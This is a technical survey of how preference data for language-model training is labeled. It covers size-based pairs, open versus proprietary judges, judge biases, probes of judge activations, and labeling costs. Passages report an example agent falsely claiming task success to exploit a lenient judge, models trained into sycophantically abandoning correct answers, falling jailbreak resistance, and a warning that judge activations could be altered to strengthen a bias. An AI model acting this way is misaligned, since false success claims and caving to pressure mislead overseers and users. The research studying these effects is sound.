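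They tested the trained models on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and following instructions:

| Preference data | Who chose the preferred response | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Tülu 3's own data | GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | model size | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen responses | GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | model size | 61.1 |
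| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | model size | 59.3 |

The new recipe matched Tülu 3's data, although GPT-4o rated the recipe's preferred responses lower on average (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). It also worked on OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 with the new recipe, 54.8 with its original preference data and 50.0 before preference training.

The row with the Qwen responses relabeled by GPT-4o is the most useful because only the labels changed. GPT-4o disagreed with the size rule on 19.5% of the pairs. If GPT-4o were always right, the size rule would have kept only 61% of the signal, yet the model trained on the size rule's labels did slightly better overall. Either the dataset was large enough to make up for the lost signal, or many of the disagreements were between responses of similar quality or were GPT-4o's mistakes.

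The two sets of labels did produce somewhat different models. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) but lower on AlpacaEval 2, a length-corrected test of open-ended responses. Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o favoured longer responses, since the model trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per response on that test.

### Why weak responses can improve a stronger model

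Imitating a weak model usually makes a stronger one worse. In an early experiment, Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and kept only responses from models weaker than Llama 3.2 3B. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO instead, with the same responses paired with the rejected ones, raised the average to 64.5. DPO trains on the difference between two responses, which can be a useful signal even if both are poor.

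A deliberately trivial experiment isolates this effect. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with two or three:

| Training | Bold sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three paired with three | 6.1 |

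Trained on pairs in which three sections were preferred to two, the model learned to turn almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number of sections, while training on pairs in which both responses had three sections barely changed it. The preference for more sections therefore caused the increase, and the model extended that preference far beyond anything in the data.

The effect on general ability was in the same direction but much smaller. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of Llama 3.2 3B raised its score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the pairs reversed lowered the score to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own responses lowered it to 62.7. Geng and colleagues ran the reversed-pair controls only in the smaller experiments, not on the Tülu 3 recipe.

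They also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. The student, the two teachers and the ideal classifier are each a direction in a high-dimensional space, and a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the ideal one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions. That difference has a component of $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ along the ideal direction, which is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are worse than the student.

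The rest of the movement is error. Let $u_0$, $u_c$ and $u_r$ be the parts of the three directions at right angles to the ideal one. The student starts to improve if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \, \langle u_0,\; u_c - u_r \rangle.$$

The left side is the useful signal, and the right side is large only if the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse one does. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so the right side is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of random pairs of teachers would help in more than 2,000 dimensions. Training must also stop before the student picks up the teachers' errors.

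The assumption that the teachers' errors are random is weak, because real language models learn from overlapping data and some faults become more common as models grow. In those cases the better teacher may show a fault more often than the worse one, and the inequality can fail.

The size of the quality gap between the two responses also matters. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o rate the responses. The trained models improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Developers can't rely on relative model size for every pair, though, because preferring the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made the 8B model being trained worse. This may be because training lowered the probability of rejected responses that were far better than its own.

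### What the Tülu 3 result leaves open

Geng and colleagues showed that Tülu 3 8B could make its gains in preference training without proprietary labels. Proprietary models still contributed to its earlier training, because the starting model had already learned from GPT-4o responses as well as human-written ones. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, and they did not test multilingual work or specialised tasks such as scientific writing. If a 3B model and a 1.5B model both fail a task completely, their responses may not differ in a way that is useful for training.

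Safety is the least reassuring part. The starting model was already good at refusing openly harmful requests, and preference training hardly changed that. Its resistance to jailbreaks fell with every dataset, including the one GPT-4o had labeled:

| Preference data | Jailbreak resistance, preferred model | Jailbreak resistance, rejected model | Jailbreak resistance after training (90.1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
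| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Tülu 3's own data | several models | several models | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |

The dataset that produced the best benchmark scores also reduced jailbreak resistance the most. It was the only one of the three size-based datasets whose preferred model was easier to jailbreak than its rejected model. Geng and colleagues suggest that the trained model learned this difference along with the useful ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell with the Llama pair, where the preferred model was the safer of the two. The researchers think the shared Tülu 3 prompts account for the general decline.

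### When a model learns the wrong difference

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, could not reproduce the success with other models. They took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and made new versions that each used responses from only one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The original data also improved all six of the other small models they tested. Data with responses from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made three of those models worse, and the other three either stayed the same or improved much less than with the original data.

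Curci and colleagues blame stylistic features such as bullet points, which RLAIF-V keeps similar by sampling both responses from one model. If the preferred model uses a feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, someone who looked only at that feature could pick out the preferred response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the other in 30%, counting bullet points gives the right answer 70% of the time. The difference may be larger within a subject. If one model uses a particular notation in 90% of its mathematical answers and the other in 10%, checking for that notation gives the right answer 90% of the time on mathematics. Adding more pairs doesn't weaken the pattern, because the same two models write every pair. With many models, the one that uses more bullet points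 sometimes writes the preferred response and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points are a less useful clue to which response is preferred.

As this explanation predicts, the models in the experiments learned to tell preferred from rejected responses more easily on single-pair data than on the original data, but did worse on the benchmarks. When the data came from more models, still ranked by size instead of by a judge, most of the trained models recovered part of the loss, so a lack of variety seems to have caused at least some of it.

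The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. The size rule worked for Geng and colleagues on OLMo 2 7B but failed for Curci and colleagues on the 1B version. The studies also used different pairs of models to write the responses, and Curci and colleagues trained on about 128,000 preference pairs, roughly half as many as Geng and colleagues. The rule can work, but a developer has to test it on the model in question.

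Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that preference training made OLMo 3 7B more likely to abandon correct answers, a side effect that benchmark averages would not reveal. They asked models factual questions, then told them their correct answers were wrong. OLMo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

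About half of its preference data used the size rule, with Qwen3 32B's responses preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's. For the other half, GPT-4.1 picked better and worse responses from a pool of 23 open models. Training on the size-based half alone raised the rate to 35%. Training on GPT-4.1's half alone produced less than half the full dataset's increase. When Blank and colleagues reversed the size-based pairs, the rate dropped to 0.6%.

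Qwen3 32B gives in to such pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the trained model learned this difference. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Yet the data contained no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn conversations, and in the eleven where a user corrected a fact, both responses correctly accepted the correction. Filtering out as many as 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect.

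More accurate labels would not have prevented this. Qwen3 32B's responses are usually better than Qwen3 0.6B's, so most of the labels were probably right. The half labeled by GPT-4.1 did less harm because its preferred responses came from many models, some of them less likely to give in. An open judge choosing from the same pool might well have had the same advantage, but Blank and colleagues did not test one.

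### How often judges reverse each other's labels

Judges may disagree about a response without reversing a preference. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models answer 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. For each question, the researchers prepared six sets of passages, three of which contained the answer. A good response relied on the passages and declined to answer if they were insufficient.

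Four language-model judges then labeled all 2,400 responses. The main judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The judges recorded whether each response attempted an answer, whether the passages supported it, and whether it was correct and complete. A fixed rule turned these labels into preferences and discarded ties, which left 1,220 pairs out of 3,600 comparisons.

When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same direction and 1.2% reversed. The rest presumably became ties. Ties reduce the amount of data, but only reversed pairs train the model in the wrong direction, and a 1.2% reversal rate would reduce the signal by just 2.4%. However, these figures measure agreement between judges, so a pair would count as preserved even if all four made the same legal mistake.

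Other choices in building the dataset made a much larger difference than this. Preferred and rejected responses often differed in length, and the reward models learned to rely on length. The best version of the data balanced the lengths and added general pairs that also tested whether a response relied on its sources. This version improved accuracy on the legal benchmark by up to 25.6 points.

### Using a judge as the reward

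Everything so far concerns stored pairs, where a labeler's mistakes affect only responses that already exist. In reinforcement learning against a judge, the model keeps generating new responses, and those the judge scores too highly become more common.

A judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how accurate it will be as training proceeds. Suppose an agent can't yet do a task. It admits failure in 95% of its attempts and falsely claims success in the other 5%. The judge rejects every admission but accepts 80% of the false claims, so it is right about 96% of the attempts. Only false claims earn a reward, so training makes them more frequent. Once the agent always claims success, the same judge is right 20% of the time. This is reward over-optimisation, in which the judge's scores keep rising while the real quality of the work stalls or falls.

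Something similar can happen with stored pairs, as with the bold headings, but the model can only exploit patterns already in the data. The *Olmo 3* technical report (2025) says that scores on individual tasks peak at a certain amount of size-based preference data and then decline.

Online DPO lies between the two methods, because its pairs come from the model's latest responses. Xu and colleagues used it for Apertus 1.5, pairing the responses that the judge scored highest and lowest. When they applied the best settings for their 8B model to the older Apertus 1.0 70B, its average response shrank from 280 to 160 tokens. Its coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3 and its mathematics score from 27.2 to 20.7, while its scores for chat and following instructions rose. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, prevented the damage.

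This looks like over-optimisation, since some measures improved sharply as others collapsed. But Xu and colleagues attribute it to training settings, and unstable training could produce the same pattern even with a perfect judge.

None of these experiments trains the same model against both an open judge and a proprietary one, so they can't show which kind holds up longer. Accepting fewer false successes should help, and the best proprietary judges do accept fewer. Yet even Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 30% of the hard failures in the tests by Sun and colleagues, so a model trained against it would still have many mistakes to find.

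A program is a safer choice than a judge where it can do the job. Before preference training, Apertus 1.5 goes through a reinforcement learning stage in which software compares mathematical answers with known solutions, runs code against tests and checks whether responses meet the stated constraints. Judges later assess qualities that a program can't check, such as helpfulness.

### What open developers use now

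Open developers have settled on different labelers, and some have no labeler at all for part of their data:

| Model | What decides which response is preferred |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 7B | model size for about half the pairs, GPT-4.1 for most of the rest |
| Instella-MoE | model size |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Qwen3.6 27B |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Qwen3 235B, then Qwen3.6 27B |

Olmo 3's developers combined the two sources because each improved different skills. So a prominent fully open project still relied on a proprietary labeler in late 2025, though only for part of its data. The developers also found that a large difference in quality between the two responses in each pair was critical, whichever source they used.

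Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. Its developers reused preference pairs made for Olmo 3's reasoning model, in which step-by-step reasoning from Qwen3 32B is preferred to reasoning from Qwen3 0.6B. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), preference training with DPO at first made the model less accurate, although the same recipe had not harmed a conventional model. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts, preference training improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning, so the labels probably did not cause the initial drop in accuracy.

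The Apertus developers took their prompts from Olmo 3's preference data but discarded its responses and labels. For the 70B model's stored pairs, 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters responded to each prompt. Qwen3 235B scored every response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and following instructions, and the responses with the highest and lowest averages became the pair. Among the preferred responses, 86.5% scored at least 4.9, while 96.7% of the rejected ones scored below 2. A judge would have to be badly wrong to reverse a pair like that, so a few points of difference in the judge's benchmark accuracy probably matter little here.

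The full preference training, using only open judges, raised the 8B model's average on the developers' benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% and the 70B model's from 55.3% to 61.2%. This is good evidence that developers can now do preference training without proprietary labels, although Xu and colleagues did not train a version on proprietary labels for comparison.

Choosing such extreme pairs reduces the variety of the data. Three small models wrote 73% of the rejected responses, and models from the Qwen family wrote 76% of the preferred ones. A model trained on such data could learn to imitate Qwen's style as well as its quality, if Curci and colleagues' argument holds here. Qwen3 235B, the judge, wrote 21.6% of the preferred responses, and Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out that it favoured its own writing.

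## Biases that judges pass on, and how open weights help to find them

A model trained on a judge's labels learns the judge's consistent mistakes, and four kinds are common enough to have their own tests. A judge may reward length or style over substance, favour its own outputs, favour models that learned from its data, or assess an answer about an image without using the image. Both open and proprietary judges can have these biases. If the judge has open weights, researchers can also look inside the model for the cause of a bias and sometimes disable it.

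### Length and style

A judge that often picks the longer response isn't necessarily biased, because longer responses may contain more. To separate the two, researchers compare the judge with people on the same pairs and control for other differences. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, did this with 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, for which researchers had already chosen the better answer. In simplified form, their model is

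$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_0 + \beta_L\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + \beta_U\,\Delta_{\text{unique content}} + \beta_C\,\Delta_{\text{citations}} + \dots$$

Each $\Delta$ is the difference between answers A and B in one feature, so $\beta_L$ measures how strongly length affects the choice when the other features are equal. Hou and colleagues fitted the model separately to people's choices and to those of four open-weight judges. Length had no clear effect on people's choices. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork-Critic 70B, the only one of the four trained specifically to judge, had almost no such preference. Telling the judges to ignore length left at least 97% of their decisions unchanged.

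Skywork-Critic also penalized extra citations more than people did. When an answer had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, its chance of winning fell by 12.8 percentage points with Skywork-Critic and by 3.5 with people. All four judges favored answers that cited a wider variety of sources, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 for people. The judges couldn't open any of those sources, so they were responding to how well referenced an answer looked.

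Hou and colleagues tested no proprietary judges, but Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, compared one of each kind. Their benchmark has 1,000 social media videos whose point is a joke or an irony that a literal description would miss. Eight open models explained each video, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the explanations out of 12 with a human-written explanation as a reference. Wang and colleagues then had an open judge, Qwen3-Omni 30B, score the same explanations with the same instructions:

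| Source of the explanations | Score from Gemini | Rank | Score from Qwen3-Omni | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.00 | 1 | 11.89 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B, thinking | 5.36 | 2 | 10.22 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B, no thinking | 4.98 | 3 | 10.13 | 3 |
| EchoInk-R1 7B | 3.11 | 4 | 6.74 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 3.02 | 5 | 6.43 | 6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.31 | 6 | 5.03 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 1.69 | 7 | 3.25 | 9 |
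| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.64 | 8 | 6.19 | 7 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.74 | 9 | 8.16 | 4 |

The open judge's scores rose weakly with the length of the explanation (a correlation of 0.14), while Gemini's fell weakly (−0.16). MiniCPM-o 2.6 wrote 321 words on average, while the other systems wrote between 24 and 70. It ranked ninth under Gemini and fourth under the open judge, and no other system moved more than two places. Gemini deducted an average of 2.0 points from MiniCPM-o 2.6's explanations for merely describing the video, while the open judge deducted 0.75.

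Gemini's preference for short explanations could also be a bias, so the comparison needs human judgments. For 200 pairs of explanations, annotators judged whether one was better, both were good or both were poor. Gemini gave the same verdict 68% of the time and Qwen3-Omni 41%. Raw agreement is a weak measure here, because the annotators called both explanations poor in 138 of the pairs, so a judge that always did the same would have scored 69%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.41 for Gemini and 0.13 for Qwen3-Omni, so Gemini still agreed clearly more with the annotators. Qwen3-Omni, the open judge, mostly erred by accepting explanations that the annotators had rejected.

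A similar check gave a much better result for an open judge. *MMLongCite* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can answer questions about long documents and videos and cite the pages or frames that support each statement. GPT-5.2 graded the models' answers, and the open judge, Qwen3.6 27B, graded them again. The two rankings were almost identical, with correlations of 0.999 for citations and 0.993 for correctness. Qwen3.6 27B gave correctness scores that were 4.3 points higher on average, but it scored nearly all the models higher.

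This test was easier in some ways, because the judges mostly had to decide whether a page supported a statement or whether an answer matched a reference. Style is less likely to sway those decisions than a decision about whether someone has understood a joke. The models were also far apart, with citation scores from about 6 to 84 on one group of tasks, so even a fairly biased judge could have ranked most of them correctly. The two answers in a preference pair are often much closer in quality.

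### A judge's own outputs and its students' outputs

A strong model may score its own outputs highly because they are good. One way to detect self-preference is to replace the judge with an unrelated one and see whether its own family loses more than other models do. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison in the opposite direction, from GPT-5.2 to Qwen3.6 27B:

| Average change in score | Qwen models | Other models |
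|---|---|---|
| Citations | −0.05 | +0.16 |
| Correctness | +4.82 | +3.90 |

With the Qwen judge, Qwen models gained about 0.9 points more than others on correctness and 0.2 less on citations, so the judge showed no clear preference for its own family. Zhou and colleagues caution that consistent rankings don't rule out every bias of a particular judge. They also compared judges with human graders. On answers from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Qwen3.6 27B and GPT-5.2 agreed with the humans equally well (a kappa of 0.91 for both). On answers from Doubao 1.6, a proprietary ByteDance model, Qwen3.6 27B had a kappa of 0.79, against 0.94 for GPT-5.2. That difference is worth investigating, but 80 answers from each model are too few to establish favouritism.

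The video benchmark is harder to interpret. Qwen3-Omni accepted 80% of the explanations from its own no-thinking version, while Gemini accepted 57%. But Qwen3-Omni was lenient with all nine sources, and this 23-point difference is close to their average of 25. On the 12-point scale, its own version scored 5.2 points higher with Qwen3-Omni as the judge than with Gemini, compared with an average increase of 4.1. That might be self-preference, or the two judges' scales might differ most in that range.

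Preference leakage is a related problem in which a judge favours models trained on its outputs or labels. Suppose model A supplied the training data for one student model and model B for another. A's student wins 60% of comparisons when A judges and 50% when B judges. At least one judge must be wrong about how often A's student is better, and leakage is a likely reason. If people prefer A's student 55% of the time, each judge favours its own student by five percentage points.

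This could affect some of the results already discussed. Silkie was trained on GPT-4V's ratings, and one of its hallucination benchmarks uses GPT-4, a closely related model, as the judge. Qwen models generated most of the preferred responses for Apertus 1.5 70B, so a Qwen judge would be a poor choice for testing it against unrelated models.

The family check by Zhou and colleagues could miss leakage. If another company had trained its model on Qwen's outputs, that model would count as one of the "other models", raise the group's average and hide the effect. Neither experiment shows whether open or proprietary judges are more prone to leakage. Addressing leakage requires knowing what each model was trained on, so published training data are more useful here than published weights.

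### Judging an image answer without using the image

A judge may prefer the more detailed of two descriptions without checking either against the image. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) cites work by Zou and colleagues in which giving judges the image improved their accuracy on VL-RewardBench by less than 5%.

A common test for this problem is to change the image and see whether the verdict follows. Take the photograph of the clock at 11:20 and an answer that gives the time as just before four. A judge should reject the answer. An editor then moves the hands in the photograph so that the clock does read just before four, and the judge should now accept the same answer. Khanbayov and Kurban define a grounding score as

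$$G = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ is how often the verdict changes after such edits and $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ is how often it changes after the image file has merely been re-encoded, with its content intact. A judge that ignores the image scores 0.

They argue that a judge with a low score may be ignoring the image, or may be using it but failing to detect the edit, for example because the clock is small. To distinguish these cases, they add a second test on the original photograph, in which the judge scores a correct answer and one with an injected visual error. The detection rate $D$ is how often the judge gives the correct answer the higher score. Guessing would give a $D$ of at most 0.5.

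Let $\pi_1$ be the probability that the judge reads the original image correctly and $\pi_2$ the probability that it reads the edited one correctly. If the judge decides only by comparing its reading with the answer, and never happens to misread the original as the injected error, then $D = \pi_1$ and $\Delta_{\text{flip}} = \pi_2$. It follows that

$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (D - G) - \Delta_{\text{null}}.$$

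Suppose a judge reads the original clocks correctly 80% of the time and the edited ones 50% of the time, and changes 5% of its verdicts after re-encoding. Its detection rate is 0.80, but its grounding score is 0.45. Someone who saw only the grounding score would underestimate how well the judge reads ordinary photographs.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets, two of which had only 16 and 22 items. These are averages over the four:

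| Judge | Weights | Grounding score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | closed | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM 8B (trained to judge) | open | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | open | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | open | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3 8B | open | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 0.20 | 0.50 |
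| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | open | −0.01 | 0.48 |

Whether a judge's weights are public explains little of this. The four general open judges averaged a detection rate of 0.60, the same as the three older proprietary ones, and a small open model trained to judge came close to the newest proprietary model. The proprietary judges did change more of their verdicts when the image was blank (77%, against 24% for the general open judges) or belonged to another question (57%, against 41%). But a judge can react to a missing image without checking the content of the images it is given.

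On the two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on only about half of the edits whose subject it could read in the original. In 6 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge's grounding score was below 0.20, which would suggest that it ignored the image, but its detection rate was above 0.5. Llama 3.2 Vision, for example, scored 0 for grounding on 22 science questions but detected every injected error. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend always reporting the two numbers together.

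This argument corrects a misleading test, but a detection rate of 0.65 still means that the judges miss many visual errors. Neither number predicted which judges would choose wrong answers when selecting from several candidates. On questions about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a visually wrong answer least often (11%) despite its low scores, while VisualPRM did so 42% of the time and Llama 3.2 Vision 71%. Developers should therefore test a labeler on the kind of choice it will make during labeling.

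### Looking inside a judge

Users of a proprietary judge see its answer and, with some services, the probabilities of a few likely words. Someone with the weights can get the probability of every word, which is useful for methods such as RLAIF-V that compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They can also record the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) uses the activations of 64 open-weight text judges to test whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict lacks the information it needs or has it but fails to use it. The most revealing results come from 50 of these judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the better answer looks worse on the surface. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts people's preferences from a judge's activations without changing the judge.

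| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| The judges' own verdicts, averaged over both answer orders | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe | 84.6% |
| Probe, without the influence of length and other surface features | 68.6% |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The 84.6% overstates how much information the judges contain about answer quality, because a rule that looks only at length does almost as well on this benchmark. The 68.6% is fairer, and still far above the figure for the judges' own verdicts. Many judges therefore contain information about which answer is better that doesn't reach their output.

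The probe doesn't show what causes the wrong verdicts, so Mukherjee and Sitaram altered activations inside 41 judges as they ran. They traced part of the judges' bias towards answers in a particular position to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Switching these heads off reduced the bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%. They also found a direction in the activations that corresponds to the preference for longer answers. Removing it changed their measure of this bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers.

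Removing the length bias did not make the judges agree with people more often. A judge that stops rewarding length must still base its verdict on something else, and apparently its output didn't use the better information inside the model. Getting more accurate verdicts required the probe, which has to be trained on human labels.

The probe's labels were also better than the judge's verdicts for preference training. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a 1.5B model with DPO on LLMBar pairs and tested it on 80 other pairs. It chose the right answer 46.3% of the time after training on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% after training on the probe's labels and 82.5% after training on human labels. On pairs from RewardBench 2, where the judge's verdicts were already good, the probe's labels added only one to three points.

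Across eight benchmarks, the probe's advantage over the raw verdicts was largest where length alone predicted the human label (a correlation of 0.90). On JudgeBench, the probe was no better than averaging the judge's verdicts over both answer orders. It also had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time, because they could not favour the longer or earlier of two answers. A labeler that checks single claims, as in RLAIF-V, may therefore gain less from such a probe.

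Mukherjee and Sitaram warn that the same access could be used to strengthen a bias. Someone who can remove a judge's preference for long answers can also increase it, and might then distribute the altered judge or use it to label data. People who receive only the labels could not inspect the judge's activations.

Open weights also let researchers run the same judge again later, which is why Wang and colleagues published scores from the open judge, Qwen3-Omni, alongside Gemini's, even though the open judge agreed less with people. Some of their findings held under both judges. For example, a text-only model given a transcript and the on-screen words earned 80% of the full model's score from Gemini and 82% from Qwen3-Omni. But repeating an experiment exactly requires good records as well as weights. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that they did not fix the exact revisions of their open models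 or log the dates when they used the proprietary ones.

### Whether a model can label its own outputs

One objection to self-labeling is that a model approves its own mistakes, which training then reinforces. The video benchmark gives this some support, because Qwen3-Omni accepted many more of its own explanations than Gemini did, and Gemini's judgments agreed more closely with people's.

The evidence against it includes RLAIF-V's 12B model, which hallucinated much less after labeling its own responses. The probe results suggest one reason, which is that a model's activations can contain information that its output doesn't reflect, and a different question may bring that information out. RLAIF-V's yes/no questions seem to do so without human labels, although none of these studies inspected that model's activations.

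Leniency also does less harm in preference pairs than in pass-or-fail grading, because accepting two poor explanations only produces a tie. In the video benchmark, the two judges together reversed a human preference in only three of the 200 pairs, though people had no preference in most of the others. A developer needs another labeler or a sample of human checks to catch errors that the model doesn't detect even when asked.

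### When a panel of judges helps

A panel combines several judges' verdicts, usually by majority vote. Suppose each of three judges is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 89.6\%.$$

If all three judges always make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge. If they all fail on the same 10% of items but make their other mistakes independently, the majority is right about 87% of the time.

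AI judges share many mistakes, which is why a vote among three added only about a point of accuracy in OSReward. The work on activations offers a possible explanation, since a bias direction taken from one judge also shifted another's scores. All four judges that Hou and colleagues tested overvalued a variety of citations, so a vote among them would keep that bias. Gemma and Qwen would also outvote Skywork-Critic in favour of longer answers.

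Panels of judges are more useful when their members' biases point in different directions. Gemini and Qwen3-Omni responded to length in opposite ways. Gemini ranked MiniCPM-o 2.6 ninth and Qwen3-Omni ranked it fourth, and averaging their scores would put it sixth. But if Gemini's low score was right, the average is less accurate than Gemini's score alone. A developer should compare the judges' mistakes on a human-labeled sample before combining them, and give a weak judge a vote only if it is right on items that the stronger ones get wrong.

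## Cost, terms of use, privacy and model retirement

A developer may be able to use only one of two equally accurate judges. Open judges are much cheaper for large jobs, and the main proprietary services restrict which models customers may train on the outputs. Confidentiality requirements can rule out an outside service. A company can also withdraw a proprietary judge while researchers still need it to check published results.

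### What 100,000 labels cost

Suppose a developer wants labels for 100,000 pairs of text responses. Each request contains the instructions, the prompt and both responses, about 1,500 tokens, and the judge writes 300 tokens of explanation and verdict. The developer submits each pair twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time. That makes 200,000 requests, with 300 million input tokens and 60 million output tokens.

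The estimate for the proprietary judge uses Anthropic's November 2025 list price for Claude Opus 4.5, which was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At these prices, input and output cost $1,500 each. Newer models may cost more or less, and the total changes in proportion. A further assumption is that the provider charges half price for requests that can wait several hours.

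The estimate for the open judge assumes Qwen3.6 27B running on one rented Nvidia B300, a data-centre chip. Renting one cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to an index cited by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the chip handles many requests at once, at assumed speeds of 10,000 tokens a second for reading and 2,000 for writing, reading and writing take 8.3 hours each. A careless set-up could be several times slower.

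| 100,000 pairs, each judged twice | 300 tokens per verdict | 3,000 tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary judge, list price | $3,000 | $16,500 |
| Proprietary judge, half price | $1,500 | $8,250 |
| Open judge on a rented B300 | $120 | $660 |

The second column is closer to the cost of a judge that reasons at length before answering. Labeling 271,000 prompts for Tülu 3 cost $10,000, which is in the same range as the proprietary figures.

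The table leaves out wages. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs two days to get the open judge running, that adds $1,600, and the open judge no longer saves money on short verdicts at half price. Its savings are much clearer in reinforcement learning, where a judge scores every new response. At the same number of tokens per request, ten million scores would cost $150,000 at list price and about $6,000 on rented chips.

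Checking claims one at a time also multiplies the number of requests. With ten claims per response, a pair of responses takes 20 questions, each including the image. At 1,000 input tokens per question and almost no output, 100,000 pairs would cost about $10,000 with the proprietary judge and $400 with the open one.

As a historical comparison, RLAIF-V collected its data in 48 hours on eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, using 384 chip-hours. If that covered all four rounds, or 16,000 prompts, and an A100 costs $2 an hour, this cost $768, or just under five cents a prompt, including both writing and labeling the responses. Yu and colleagues kept at most two pairs per prompt. At that rate, 100,000 pairs would take 1,200 chip-hours and cost $2,400.

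### Terms of use and licences

Paying for labels doesn't necessarily give a developer the right to train on them. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API had a similar restriction.

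A restriction on output would ordinarily cover a verdict or a score, because the service returns it. Anthropic evidently agrees, since it has listed grading among the uses it considers illicit.

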